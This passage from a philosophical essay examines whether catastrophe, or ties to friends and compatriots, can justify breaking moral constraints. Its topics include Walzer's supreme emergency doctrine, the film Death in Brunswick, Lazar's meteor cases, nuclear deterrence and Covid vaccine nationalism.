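Christopher Toner reads Walzer as making a bigger claim, that some disasters would tend to destroy the institution of morality, so we suspend one moral principle to protect all the others. Some of Walzer's later remarks suggest this. Primoratz finds the idea unintelligible, and points out that even in Nazi and Soviet camps, prisoners and guards went on thinking and acting morally. If morality survived there, it would probably survive the fall of a government.

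### Any nation or one's own?

Walzer could be proposing a threshold that applies to everyone, so that the end of any people is bad enough to override the constraint against killing. Or he could be permitting each nation to put itself first.

The combined function from the ticking bomb case helps to show what is at issue. It let an official wrong *v* people only if this saved at least 500 + 500 × *v* others. Apply the same invented numbers to killing, and suppose that two nations face extermination, one with 50 million people and one with 300,000. Each can survive only by bombing 10,000 foreign civilians. The rule requires saving about five million people, so the large nation may do it and the small one may not. To avoid this, Walzer could give the survival of a community a value of its own, *K*, measured in lives:

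*s* + *K* ≥ 500 + 500 × *v*.

If *K* is five million, both nations may kill 10,000 people, but only the large one may kill 20,000. Their rights become nearly equal only when *K* is so large that population hardly matters. If *K* is a billion, the large nation may kill about 2.1 million foreigners and the small one about two million, more than six times its own population.

Daniel Statman thinks that most people would side with the threatened community even if it were very small and the other side consisted largely of innocent people. He concludes that choosing the lesser evil cannot explain this judgement, and looks to self-defence instead. Self-defence does allow you to kill several attackers to save your own life, but the children of Hamburg were not attacking anyone. Statman admits in *Moral Tragedies, Supreme Emergencies and National-Defence* (2006) that such cases violate essential conditions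 of self-defence. It may be better to say that Walzer was wrong about small nations, and that numbers do count.

A huge *K* would not be favouritism if everyone had to count it for every nation. Suppose that neutral Sweden could have saved the British from extermination by bombing German cities. If the survival of any people can justify the bombing, Sweden would have been justified too. If the justification is a leader's special duty to his own citizens, it applies only to Britain. Now suppose that a nation can survive only by exterminating an innocent nation of the same size. Impartially, the survival of each counts equally, so saving the first cannot outweigh both the loss of the second and the constraint. The first nation must therefore accept its fate, whereas a licence to favour one's own might permit the extermination.

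Walzer gives some support to each reading. He calls the survival and freedom of political communities "the highest values of international society", and these values concern Sweden as much as Britain. But he also says that leaders may sacrifice themselves, but not their countrymen, to uphold the moral law. The impartial reading is easier to defend, because it offers a justification for the killing that one could give to the victims. Telling them that they are not British would not justify killing them.

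It also fits what he says about the victims. He observes that people would have found the deliberate bombing of French cities harder to accept, because Britain had special commitments to the French. But French and German civilians had the same status, and the bombing was no less terrible because the dead were German. In *Emergency Ethics* he also mentions one loss greater than the end of one's own community, "the destruction of humanity itself". A state therefore could not use his argument to justify saving itself by an act that would kill everyone.

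### Enemies and ordinary defeats

Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, asks whether the idea of supreme emergency applies neutrally, so that our enemies could use it too. It must apply neutrally on the impartial reading. A country might start a war, lose it, and learn that the victors plan to exterminate its people. Its government would be to blame for the war, but its children would not, and extermination would destroy their community as completely as it would an innocent country's.

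The practical problem is that each government judges its own danger. Stephen Nathanson, as Primoratz reports, notes that many Americans would have thought "supreme emergency" described their situation well after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Bin Laden's supporters probably saw Western culture as a threat to everything decent in their own lives. A government losing a race to build advanced AI might also claim a supreme emergency.

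Waldron reads Walzer as thinking aloud about what happens, and ought to happen, when the stakes are so high that the ordinary restraints on fighting are no longer viable, rather than as proposing an amendment to the laws of war. On this reading, bombing cities remains a crime, and a leader who orders it has to answer for it. Walzer writes of accepting "the burdens of criminality" and, according to Bellamy, thinks Britain was right not to honour Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, after the war. Leaders who expect such disgrace have at least some reason not to treat every setback as an emergency.

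Waldron also asks whether the stakes have to be the extinction of one society or of a whole civilisation. The case of Britain in 1940 does little to answer this, because Hitler threatened both.

Ordinary defeat does not meet the threshold. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin said that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has. Walzer answers that it depends on what is behind the wall. A defeated country might lose a strip of territory, pay an indemnity or get a new government, or its conquerors might murder millions of its people. Only something close to the last of these could justify killing civilians.

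A state also may not act too early. In early 1940 Churchill wanted to mine neutral Norway's waters to stop shipments of Swedish iron ore to Germany, and was already calling the situation a supreme emergency. Britain laid the mines on 8 April and Germany invaded Norway the next day. Walzer allows that a real emergency could override a neutral country's rights, but the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle. Churchill argued that Britain was fighting for small countries like Norway. Walzer replies that the Norwegians were entitled to decide for themselves whether to join the war, even if they were blind or selfish.

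Walzer's discussion of Hiroshima adds another limit. In 1945 President Truman's advisers expected as many as a million more American casualties if the war went on, and far higher Japanese losses. But much of this slaughter would have been America's own doing, in pursuit of unconditional surrender, and Walzer argues that the United States owed the Japanese an attempt at negotiation first. Under Cook's rule about the ticking bomb, a danger doesn't count if someone creates it in order to reach the threshold. It also shouldn't count, however large it is, if a state could end it by demanding less.

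### Excuses, absolute bans and a higher bar

Brian Orend thinks that killing civilians in a supreme emergency is always wrong but may be excusable. He compares it to the act of someone who, terrified of a murderer, uses a bystander as a shield. We would not call this right, but we might decide that he acted on animal instinct and decline to blame him. Orend argues that a threatened country will likewise do whatever it can to survive. His view keeps the constraint against killing civilians intact and takes the victims seriously.

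The excuse of animal panic does not fit the British government very well. Primoratz points out that Churchill and his colleagues discussed the bombing in committees and weighed it against the alternatives. Orend also gives threatened countries rules to follow, such as acting only as a last resort and appealing first for international help, but someone calm enough to follow rules can hardly plead panic. He describes the choice as a tragedy in which every option is wrong. In a 2006 paper, Statman examines this solution and concludes that it is attractive but fails.

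C. A. J. Coady rejects the exemption altogether. He asks why only states should have it, since a rebel movement may also speak for a people, and many livelihoods depend on a large corporation. If all of them can claim an emergency, such claims will no longer be rare, so he would rather condemn all terrorism, by states or by anyone else. He is right to question reserving the exemption for states, and Walzer later conceded that a group without a state might be justified in terrorism to prevent genocide. But we can extend the exemption to stateless peoples without extending it to corporations, because a corporation's collapse does not destroy a people.

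Bellamy also wants an absolute ban on deliberately attacking civilians. He thinks this is realistic because in an emergency leaders may take greater risks with enemy civilians' lives, provided that they aim at military targets and only foresee the deaths. But Neu (2014) argues in *The supreme emergency of war* that leaders who have moral reasons to do something that will foreseeably kill innocent people are already in a supreme emergency, whether or not they intend the deaths. The bombing statistics partly support him. A crew aiming at a factory in 1941 could be more confident of killing civilians than of damaging the factory, and it would be strange if the aim alone turned an emergency measure into normal warfare.

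Bellamy also objects that Walzer contradicts himself by basing the protection of civilians on human rights and then letting a utilitarian calculation override those rights. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer, arguing that the exemption is tightly limited and consistent with Walzer's pluralism about moral values and the importance he gives to political community. Any threshold deontologist should agree there is no contradiction, but Lund's defence does less to show where Walzer's threshold lies.

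Primoratz finds that Walzer describes the danger in several different ways, from the collapse of morality to a threat to a community's "survival and freedom". He thinks the loss of political independence is plainly not enough to justify deliberately killing civilians. In his own account, only a *moral disaster* can justify it, and he recognises just two kinds, the extermination of an entire people and its violent expulsion from its land, whether or not that people has a state. He excludes enslavement because enslaved people can still hope for freedom.

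This threshold is better than Walzer's because a government cannot easily pass off a lost war as an extermination. Primoratz answers the objection that any exception invites abuse by asking us to imagine telling a people about to be exterminated that they must accept it because their resistance might set a bad precedent, which few of us could do.

The threat to Britain itself did not meet this standard, since Germany was not about to exterminate the British. But by 1941 the Nazis were murdering Jews across eastern Europe. So the best case for the bombing would appeal to what a Nazi victory meant for other peoples, and would have little to do with Britain putting itself first. Even that case needs evidence that bombing German homes would end the murders. Primoratz, who considers the whole campaign an unmitigated atrocity, does not think anyone had such evidence.

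### An emergency with no enemy

Floods and diseases can also destroy a community. The philosopher Per Sandin asks whether the doctrine applies to these threats, and imagines a group of poor farmers who live very close to their pigs and ducks. A new and deadly flu virus is emerging among them, but they know nothing about it and there is no time to explain. Our community will be almost wiped out unless we isolate them or force them to take drugs with gruesome and sometimes lethal side effects.

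Sandin thinks a version of Walzer's argument covers this case, because a virus can end a way of life as thoroughly as an army can. He also thinks the case exposes a flaw in it. Suppose the only way to save our small community would kill a vast number of people scattered around the world, many more than the flu would. Since no other community would disappear, Walzer's view seems to favour saving ours. The formula above gives the same result when *K* is enormous. Anyone who finds this unacceptable should make *K* smaller, and then a small nation can no longer do everything that a large one can.

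The farmers also lack the connection, however thin, that German civilians had to the German war effort. In most discussions of supreme emergency, the victims belong to the nation that poses the threat, which probably makes killing them seem more like self-defence than it is. Only the size of the disaster could justify a government in harming the farmers.

### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence raises the question of how long an emergency can last. A nuclear state tries to prevent an attack by threatening to destroy the attacker's cities. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared this to preventing road accidents by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. Walzer thinks the comparison overlooks that the hostages of deterrence lead normal lives and that most of them seldom think about the threat. But he agrees that the threat is immoral, because it is a commitment to mass murder in certain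 circumstances and thousands of trained people stand ready to carry it out.

He still accepts deterrence, at least for now. A country without a deterrent would be at the mercy of any nuclear power willing to threaten it, and so, he writes, "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition". The philosopher Gregory Kavka reached a similar position through a different argument. He argued that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, if forming it prevents the disaster.

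Walzer applies both of his conditions more loosely to deterrence. His defence of the early bombing depended on the exceptional evil of Nazism. For deterrence he requires only that a country would lose values central to its existence as an independent state if it surrendered, which is close to the standard that Primoratz rejects. The danger is also less imminent. Britain faced an invasion that might come within months, while deterrence is meant to prevent a war that has not come since 1945. A threat does less harm than a massacre, so it can reasonably require less justification. But deterrence works only if the state might carry out its threat, and doing so would cause far more harm than Bomber Command did.

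Much of that harm could fall on uninvolved countries. Fallout crosses borders, and smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests on other continents. Walzer mentions that a nuclear war might destroy "possibly … everyone else too", but his chapter on deterrence is mainly about the nuclear powers and their hostages. His chapter on Norway is more relevant to neutral countries. If Britain had no right to force the Norwegians into its struggle by mining their waters, it is hard to see how two nuclear powers could have the right to force all of South America into theirs.

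Defenders of deterrence would say that it also protects neutral countries by preventing a war that would kill their people. That may be true, and if so, those countries have much less to complain about. But deterrence is also meant to save the nuclear states from foreign domination. A farmer in Paraguay gains little from that, yet he bears some of the risk without having been asked.

Walzer does attach a condition that would help the farmer. States that rely on necessity must look for a way out of it and "even … take risks" to find one. On that view, a nuclear power that rejected a workable disarmament treaty because the treaty would make its own citizens slightly less safe could no longer claim that it had no choice.

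## The friend who hides a body: whether special ties lower the threshold

A government's duty to its own citizens might permit it to do things for them that a neutral country could not. Friendship raises the same question on a smaller scale. In the film *Death in Brunswick*, Carl is a cook at a nightclub. The club's heavies beat up the kitchen hand, Mustapha, who hears that Carl was behind it. Mustapha lunges at Carl, impales himself on the long fork Carl is holding, and dies. Carl rings his best friend, Dave, who says they must call the police. Carl begs him not to, because he couldn't cope with prison. They take the body to the cemetery where Dave works, and Dave breaks into a coffin in an open grave and stamps on the corpse inside to make room for Mustapha. Later they tell Mustapha's widow and son that they know nothing about his disappearance.

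Dean Cocking and Jeannette Kennett, who introduced the film to philosophers, think that Dave does wrong but is a good friend, so friendship can be morally dangerous. Daniel Koltonski thinks that Dave should defer to Carl's judgement about what to do. Löschke (2025) argues in *Agent-Relative Deontological Thresholds* that Dave has a moral duty to help Carl, although a stranger who did the same things would act wrongly. On this view, override thresholds can be *agent-relative*, meaning that they differ between agents, for instance because of the agents' ties to those they would save.

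Löschke points out that Dave would feel guilty if he refused and that Carl would resent it. The duty also doesn't seem to depend on what Dave wants, since he is very reluctant to help. This is some evidence that friendship makes a moral demand on Dave, but it doesn't show that the demand outweighs the reasons against helping, since people also feel guilty when they refuse to lend a friend money for gambling.

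### Stronger reasons or a different threshold

The simplest explanation would be that friendship strengthens Dave's reason to help. Let *G* again be the good that breaking a constraint would do, and *C* the strength of the reason against breaking it. If friendship multiplies the good by *m*, Dave may help when

*m* × *G* > *C*.

For a stranger *m* is 1, and for a best friend it might be 10.

Löschke rejects this explanation because it would make some nepotism obligatory. Suppose a politician can give his unqualified children lucrative government jobs. Being their father strengthens his reason to benefit them, and handing out jobs is surely less bad than what Dave does to two corpses and a widow. So if a special tie can justify Dave's actions, Löschke argues, it should also require the politician to hand out the jobs, which is absurd.

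But a defender of the formula can treat the two cases differently. Prison might ruin Carl's life, while the politician's children would only miss out on a salary they had no claim to. Ten times that modest benefit can still be less than *C*. The politician also holds a public office that forbids him to favour his family.

Löschke prefers the takeover version of threshold deontology, in which consequences count only once there is a catastrophe to avert. They therefore count for Dave, who can avert one, but not for the politician, who can't. However, if Carl's sentence would be slightly too short to be a catastrophe, his suffering would not count at all as a reason to lie to the widow.

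### What a friend knows

Löschke uses "moral catastrophe" to mean any outcome bad enough to make breaking a particular constraint permissible. One man's imprisonment could be bad enough to justify a lie, though not torture. Löschke assumes that it is unjust when good people suffer, and that people don't become friends with those they consider vicious. Dave has known Carl for years and thinks he is a decent man, despite his weakness and vanity. Dave can therefore reasonably judge that Carl doesn't deserve prison for an accident, and that sending him there would be a catastrophe. Löschke concludes that Dave is justified in covering up the death because he can reasonably judge that he is. A stranger knows only that night's events and can't make the same judgement. Dave couldn't make it either if Carl had killed Mustapha deliberately and cruelly.

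This looks like a difference in evidence more than a difference in thresholds. If two surgeons follow the same rule, to operate only if a tumour is malignant, and only one of them has seen the biopsy, then only she may operate. On this reading, a stranger who learned enough about Carl would be in the same position as Dave.

Löschke answers that a stranger can't learn it in the right way. Even someone who had watched Carl's whole life on television would know only *that* he is kind, whereas Dave has received his kindness. Löschke compares this with the difference between reading a proof that God exists and having a religious experience. Mistakes about thresholds are serious in either direction, so he sets a very high standard of certainty and thinks hardly anything short of direct acquaintance can meet it.

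Knowing Carl may well make Dave more certain, but it doesn't obviously make him more accurate. Courts keep a defendant's best friend off the jury because friendship distorts judgement. The television viewer would also know how Carl treats people who aren't his friends, which seems at least as relevant to what Carl deserves. When someone reasonably but wrongly believes he is justified, we usually say he has an excuse. It is odd that the widow's claim to know what happened to her husband should depend on how well her informant knows Carl.

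### Friends and compatriots

Löschke's argument about friends doesn't carry over to nations, because a prime minister can't vouch from experience for millions of strangers. A former ambassador might know more people in a foreign capital than in most towns at home.

Acquaintance also matters less in the emergencies that governments face. Dave's knowledge of Carl is useful because it is unclear whether Carl deserves prison. But nobody has to know the 50,000 people below a bursting dam to see that they don't deserve to drown, and foreigners can see this as well as compatriots can. A lower threshold for saving compatriots would therefore need some other basis.

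One possible basis for national partiality that McMahan examines is instrumental. Nations give people a sense of belonging and make strangers willing to sacrifice for one another. If people can't enjoy these benefits without favouring their compatriots, perhaps we should accept the favouritism, as we accept the favouritism that comes with love. But national feeling also produces chauvinism and hostility, and McMahan thinks people could get the same benefits from having many loyalties at once, for example as a southerner, a socialist, a vegetarian and a squash player. He expects that such people would be less willing to die or kill for their groups.

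He admits that most people may be psychologically incapable of this. If they are, the instrumental case for partiality is stronger than he allows. But it would still support partiality only to the extent that partiality does more good than harm, counting the effects on foreigners, and it is hard to see how a general willingness to endanger foreigners could do that.

McMahan also rejects the idea behind Goodin's lifeguard example, that special duties are an efficient way to divide up general ones. He finds this a grotesque account of why parents should look after their children. The objection is stronger for families than for states, where administrative convenience is a believable explanation of special duties.

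Similarity between compatriots probably doesn't make the national tie matter in itself. McMahan describes experiments in which people who were told that they tended to overestimate the number of dots on a screen began to favour other overestimators, so people can feel partial to a group even when membership has no moral importance. Shared values seem more promising, but no value belongs to all the members of a nation and to nobody else. Even if one did, it would at most permit some favouritism. Two philosophers who both love rational argument don't owe each other anything special for that reason, and if they did, one of them could escape the duty by changing their values.

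McMahan finds two better grounds. Compatriots benefit from one another's contributions to a common life, so fairness requires them to contribute in return. They also owe gratitude to the nation itself, which gave them their language, much of their culture and many of the institutions they depend on. This second duty is partly why they help other citizens, since doing so helps the nation to flourish.

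Gratitude and fair play are good reasons to pay taxes and preserve cathedrals, but poor reasons to harm foreigners. If a surgeon once saved your life, you owe her a great deal, but you can't repay her by taking a stranger's kidney, because debts of this kind must be met from your own resources.

McMahan's conclusions about outsiders are similar. He allows partiality much less scope when we cause harm than when we give benefits or prevent harm, and least of all when we use harm as a means. A parent may not kill an innocent child for organs, even to save two of their own children. McMahan thinks the limits on favouring compatriots are likely to be stricter still, because the tie between compatriots is weaker.

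### Shared history and the grenade

Another ground for partiality applies even when compatriots are strangers. Hurka (1997), in *The justification of national partiality*, asks whether favouring one's nation is more like favouring one's family or one's race. According to Jeremy Davis's summary in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* (2021), Hurka bases partiality on a shared history of doing good or suffering evil. On this view, the reasons for partiality are stronger the more people have interacted and the more good they have produced together. For example, two British citizens who have never met have both helped to pay for a health service that has saved a great many lives.

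Shared history explains better than acquaintance does why a nation might matter, but it doesn't match citizenship exactly. Canadians and Britons fought the Nazis together, and a migrant who became a British citizen last year has contributed very little to the health service.

Hurka also applies partiality to killing. In his example, an attacker threatens a young woman, and someone else can save her only by throwing a grenade that will also kill an innocent bystander. Hurka thinks a stranger may not throw it, but her father may, even if it kills somewhat more than one bystander, as long as he isn't aiming at them. He thinks a nation at war may similarly give some preference to its own civilians over enemy civilians whom it will kill as a side effect.

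Lefkowitz (2009), in *Partiality and Weighing Harm to Non-Combatants*, rejects the analogy. He changes the example so that the grenade will kill one or more foreigners and save a compatriot, and argues that nobody may throw it. Miller, who defends national partiality, likewise would not divert a runaway trolley from a compatriot onto a foreigner. These verdicts are hard to dispute. If a bystander in Calais could divert a trolley from a French tourist onto a Belgian one, few people would want his choice to depend on the tourists' nationalities.

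### Lazar's meteors

Seth Lazar, in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* (2013), offers an argument that avoids this difficulty. He thinks that even a justified war kills many people, including soldiers, who have done nothing to lose their right to life, so its defenders need reasons strong enough to override that right. He finds such reasons in duties to family, friends and comrades, and deliberately avoids relying on duties to compatriots as such. Soldiers also cite close ties as a reason to fight. In a 1944 survey of 568 American infantrymen, the main incentives to keep fighting, after wanting to end the task, were solidarity with the group and thoughts of home and loved ones.

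His argument uses three cases:

1. A meteor will kill five people. A woman can divert it with a missile, but it will then kill one bystander.
2. One meteor is heading for five strangers and another for her daughter. She has one missile, and the meteor she diverts will land harmlessly.
3. A single meteor is heading for her daughter. She can divert it, but it will then kill one bystander.

Most people think she may divert the meteor in the first case and save her daughter in the second. Lazar goes further and says she *ought* to do both. So saving five outweighs not killing one, and saving her daughter outweighs saving five. It follows that saving her daughter outweighs not killing one, and that she should divert the meteor in the third case.

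He illustrates this with invented numbers for the strength of her reasons. Her reasons against killing the bystander come to 1,000. Her reasons to save each stranger come to 210, so for five strangers they total 1,050, and her reasons to save her daughter come to 1,100:

1,100 > 1,050 > 1,000.

With these numbers, someone with no special ties may divert a meteor onto a bystander only if this saves at least five people, since saving four would give a total of just 840, while the mother may do it to save one. Here the threshold really is agent-relative, because it differs from person to person even if everyone has the same information.

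The argument depends on why she may save her daughter in the second case. Her daughter's life might outweigh the lives of the five, as Lazar thinks, or the sacrifice might be too great to require of her. Lazar recognises this problem and illustrates it with a case. You may save your own life instead of the lives of ten strangers, and you may divert two meteors from those ten even if this kills two bystanders. But you may not divert a meteor from yourself onto two bystanders. So the fact that you may save yourself instead of the ten doesn't mean that your life outweighs theirs.

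Lazar therefore prefers to say that the mother would do wrong if she saved the five, though he admits that he has no conclusive argument for this. But a duty to rescue your daughter before strangers might no longer hold if rescuing her means killing someone. McMahan mentions this possibility in *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”* but does not pursue it.

His main objection is that the mother only redirects an existing danger, whereas soldiers almost always create new ones. If she could stop the meteor only by setting off a bomb that would kill a bystander, he thinks she may not do it. He also doubts that any but the closest ties could justify such a killing, since we would not let someone kill a bystander to save a neighbour. And a soldier who shoots an enemy usually knows at most that he has slightly reduced the danger to his own family.

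Lazar, in *A Reply to McMahan*, answers that how wrong a killing is depends on more than whether the killer intends the death. He thinks killing soldiers is among the less wrong kinds of killing, because they can usually defend themselves and have often accepted some risk. Duties to loved ones can therefore sometimes justify killing soldiers, he argues, but not deliberately killing civilians. This is a reasonable answer about soldiers, but it doesn't help a government whose plans endanger people in other countries who have accepted no risk and can't defend themselves.

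### Soldiers acting for families

Lazar still has to explain how a mother's permission passes to a soldier who has never met her daughter. He imagines marauders attacking a village of 100 families, each marauder with an innocent person tied to his horse. At first, every villager defends their own family. Later they appoint the best fighters to defend everyone, and Lazar sees no reason why the justification should disappear. Similarly, a bailiff may collect a debt owed to someone else because the creditor has authorised him.

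This is the most plausible way to extend a special permission from personal ties to a state. The state's permission comes from the millions of smaller permissions its citizens have because of their own ties. This account doesn't require strangers to love one another, since most people's loved ones live in the same country as they do.

Lazar says that duties to our loved ones can't justify war against an enemy who threatens only territory or political institutions, because protecting democracy is not obviously something we owe to our children as parents. So the argument would not support killing anyone to keep a country powerful, or even independent, unless people's lives or other vital interests were also in danger. A parent also has little reason to authorise something that might kill her own child along with everyone else's, so if a plan to defend the country could end in a global catastrophe,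 the duties Lazar appeals to count against it as well as for it.

McMahan has argued that the harm to Palestinian civilians in Israel's campaign in Gaza is disproportionate even if Israel may give special weight to its own citizens' lives. *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel’s Invasion of Gaza* (2025) replies that he bases these special duties on nationality alone and neglects accounts that base them on more than that. Lazar's is one such account, but it keeps the ban on deliberately killing civilians.

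### The navy and the fishing boat

Davis defends national partiality more directly. He argues that some relationships give us reasons to favor someone only with certain goods and in certain settings. If the cellist in your quintet can't afford a new bow, you may buy her one with money you would otherwise have given to famine relief. You have no similar reason to pay for her tennis lessons. A parent's concern for a child, by contrast, covers nearly everything in the child's life.

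Davis thinks nationality is more like the quintet. Suppose a plane crashes on a desert island and you control the scarce supplies. You have no special reason to give them to another survivor because he has the same passport as you. But suppose one of your country's naval ships arrives with room for only some of the survivors. Davis expects many people to agree that the crew may take their compatriots first, and that the crew of a fishing boat from the same country may not. The navy is an institution that compatriots share, and one of its purposes is to protect them.

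Outsiders can also make nationality relevant. Davis thinks that if terrorists attack a beach resort because everyone there comes from a particular country, the victims have reasons to favour one another that they would lack if the terrorists had chosen the resort at random.

War meets both descriptions. It threatens the institutions that compatriots share, and the enemy often attacks people because of their nationality. Davis therefore argues that partiality could still apply in war even if Lefkowitz and Miller are right about the grenade and trolley cases.

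This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an example about two strangers settles what an army may do. But the navy only chooses whom to rescue, and Davis admits that his argument doesn't show that national partiality is strong enough to justify serious harm. One of his examples suggests that it isn't. An aggressor threatens to remove the medical device that keeps your compatriot Bob alive, and you can stop him only with a grenade that will also kill two foreign bystanders. Throwing the grenade seems wrong if Bob bought the device himself. It is hard to believe that throwing it becomes permissible if the device came from a national health service, though Davis thinks this makes a significant moral difference. He adds that someone who doubts this can still accept that war is different, because it involves several of a nation's most central institutions.

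### Would a technology race qualify?

Davis doesn't discuss technology races, but we can apply his test to one. Suppose a government is racing to build a powerful new weapon because it fears a rival will build one first and use it to conquer the country. The race would probably pass the test, because a public institution is running the programme to protect its citizens' safety and self-government, and the rival threatens them as citizens of that country.

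A private company racing for profit looks more like the fishing boat. Its engineers may have gone to state schools and driven to work on public roads, but Davis says such connections are too weak to make national partiality relevant. A company working under a defence contract would be somewhere in between. The test is also rather easy for governments to pass, because the interests Davis thinks compatriots share include welfare, health and education as well as safety. A state racing mainly to make its citizens richer could therefore claim to be acting within the relationship.

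Passing the test wouldn't show what the state may do to foreigners. In Davis's war cases, the enemy has made nationality matter by attacking. A country outside the race has made no such attack, but an accident with the weapon might kill its people too. Lefkowitz argues that a neutral state's right to sovereignty may sometimes require soldiers to choose an attack that kills more of their own civilians over one that kills fewer of the neutral state's. On that view, people outside a race may have more protection than citizens of the countries in it.

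Even a generous allowance for special ties makes little difference when the possible harm is large enough. Take the combined function from the ticking bomb case, and give each compatriot's life a weight *w*:

*w* × *s* ≥ 500 + 500 × *v*.

If *w* is 1, a state may kill one foreigner only to save at least 1,000 citizens. On Lazar's numbers, a mother's reasons to save her daughter are about five times as strong as her reasons to save a stranger. If a state could favor all its citizens that much, it would need to save only 200. But if it could save 50 million citizens only by doing something that would certainly kill a billion foreigners, *w* would have to be just over 10,000 to justify the act. If the act had only a small chance of killing them, the state might need much less partiality, or none, depending on how the constraint against killing applies to risks.

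## Covid vaccines: when permission to favour compatriots runs out

In 2021, governments that could get Covid vaccines mostly gave them to their own people first. The virus was already spreading in the countries that went without, so, unlike Britain's bombers or a mother who diverts a meteor, these governments failed to help people rather than killing them. The question is therefore how far they may favour their own people. In *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism*, Emanuel, Buchanan and colleagues (2021) set the limit at the point where deaths at home have fallen to about the level of a bad influenza season.

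### Where the doses went

Governments usually practised *vaccine nationalism* by signing contracts with manufacturers. According to *Between the High Ideals and Reality*, they either offered a higher price or shared the risk of failure by ordering a vaccine before regulators had approved it. Production of a new vaccine is limited, so the early buyers left very little for anyone else.

Canada negotiated options to buy more than ten doses per resident, partly because nobody knew which vaccines would work. About 190 countries joined COVAX, an international scheme to buy vaccines and distribute them worldwide, but as Emanuel and colleagues point out, it was short of money for long periods while private deals multiplied. Schaefer and Savulescu report in *Vaccine Nationalism* that countries with 16 per cent of the world's population had bought 60 per cent of the supply.

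By 8 December 2021, a year after the first vaccination outside a trial, high-income countries had fully vaccinated 68.8 per cent of their people and low-income countries 3.57 per cent, according to *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022). The paper estimates that vaccines prevented about 180,000 deaths in low-income countries that year, and that reaching the World Health Organization's target of 40 per cent coverage would have prevented roughly another 200,000. Meanwhile, many rich countries were giving third doses, and an opinion article in Common Dreams (2021) forecast that they would have about 1.2 billion doses to spare by the end of the year.

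### Good, blind and ugly nationalists

In *Love thy neighbour?*, Ferguson and Caplan (2020) defended limited partiality before regulators had licensed any vaccine. Their "ugly" vaccine nationalist thinks that only compatriots' lives matter, or that compatriots' lives always matter more. The "blind" one accepts that foreigners are equally worthy of a vaccine but never sees it as his job to help them get one. The "good" one recognises duties to both groups and finds that they conflict. Ferguson and Caplan argue that someone who rejects all partiality would have to toss a coin to choose between an American nurse and a foreign one, or perhaps leave the vaccine unused until there was enough for every nurse in the world.

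Nicole Hassoun objected that Ferguson and Caplan simply assert that we owe less to foreigners than to fellow citizens. In *Phantom premise and a shape-shifting ism* (2021), they reply that they never claimed this. They could consistently say that the American nurse has two claims on her government, one as a human being and one as a citizen, and that neither is stronger than the foreign nurse's claim. But the two together must outweigh the foreign nurse's single claim, other things being equal, or the American would have no priority. Hassoun can still ask how much the second claim adds, and Ferguson and Caplan say they don't know where the limit of acceptable partiality lies.

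### The influenza standard

Under the "fair priority for residents" framework that Emanuel and colleagues propose, a government may keep only the doses it needs to hold deaths at a non-crisis level while also taking reasonable public health measures, such as requiring masks in public places and filtering the air in schools. They define a non-crisis level as the death toll of a worse than average, but not terrible, influenza year. Once a country reaches that level, it must share its remaining vaccine with countries still above it.

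In Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part One, with Cécile Fabre* (2021), Fabre, a co-author, explains that the count includes indirect deaths, such as those of cancer patients who can't get treatment because Covid patients have filled the hospitals. She also explains that "residents" includes immigrants without legal status. The priority therefore goes to everyone living under a government, whatever their nationality, which fits Goodin's lifeguard better than Miller's idea of a nation.

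The United States had a particularly bad influenza season in 2017–18. About 60,000 people died, which is an average of 165 a day over the year, or 0.2 for every thousand residents. If *D*(*k*) is the number of deaths a day that officials expect when they keep *k* doses and take reasonable measures, the government may keep the smallest *k* for which

*D*(*k*) ≤ 165.

Suppose that the government has 500 million doses, that each person needs two, and that officials make this (invented) forecast:

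| Americans vaccinated | Doses kept | Expected deaths a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 200 million | 900 |
| 180 million | 360 million | 165 |
| 250 million | 500 million | 40 |

The government may keep 360 million doses and must release 140 million, even though using those 140 million at home would prevent another 125 American deaths a day, or about 45,000 a year.

The forecast has to assume reasonable measures because current deaths can be misleading. Australia had only three Covid deaths between November 2020 and 24 June 2021, partly because of severe restrictions. At the American rate, a bad influenza year would kill about 5,000 of its 25 million people. The framework lets such a country keep enough vaccine to relax its restrictions without Covid deaths exceeding the influenza level. In Peru, a bad influenza year would kill about 6,500 of 32.5 million people at the same rate, but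 Covid had killed nearly 200,000 by mid-July 2021.

### Why influenza?

Emanuel and colleagues choose influenza because, like covid, it is a respiratory virus that mainly kills older and sicker people, and because societies already accept it as a background risk. Governments offer flu vaccinations every year but don't close schools or borders. When deaths rise far enough above that level, governments may take extraordinary measures at home. Emanuel and colleagues argue that the same degree of harm justifies putting residents ahead of needier foreigners. Below that level, priority for residents would mainly give them convenience and a few further reductions in risk, while foreigners could die without the vaccines.

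They count deaths because death is irreversible, nobody can compensate the victim, and officials can measure deaths more easily than other harms during a crisis. They also expect other harms to shrink as deaths fall, because hospitals, schools and shops can then work almost normally.

The argument is weakest where it moves from closing schools to keeping vaccine doses. A government that keeps schools open during a flu season is weighing its residents' lives against their education and freedom. A government deciding whether to export vaccine is weighing its residents' lives against foreigners' lives, and the death toll that is tolerable in the first case may be too high or too low a threshold for the second. The argument also implies that if Americans stopped tolerating 60,000 influenza deaths a year, their government would gain a right to keep more Covid vaccine.

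The authors reply that a rich country can hardly complain of unfair treatment when it is held to its own standard. A more principled standard would require everyone to agree, in the middle of a pandemic, on how many flu deaths governments ought to have prevented. That difficulty is a good reason to adopt the influenza level as a working rule, but it doesn't show that the moral limit lies exactly there. The rule also gives governments much more guidance than Ferguson and Caplan do.

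### Large losses abroad for small gains at home

Kalen Fredette raises a related problem in *Global Interdependence, Just Vaccine Allocation, and Compensatory Justice* (2025). A rich country whose deaths are still above the limit might vaccinate its less vulnerable residents before sending anything abroad. A healthy 25-year-old American would then get a dose that could have protected an elderly Peruvian. The framework allows this if the country needs the dose to get its deaths down, however little that dose contributes.

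An alternative is to compare what a batch of doses would do in each place. Let *h* be the number of lives it would save at home, *f* the number it would save abroad, and *w* again the extra weight that a state may give its own people. The state may keep the batch only if

*w* × *h* ≥ *f*.

The state isn't breaking a constraint, so no fixed penalty applies. The table compares the two rules for a country the size of the United States, with *w* set at 5 for illustration.

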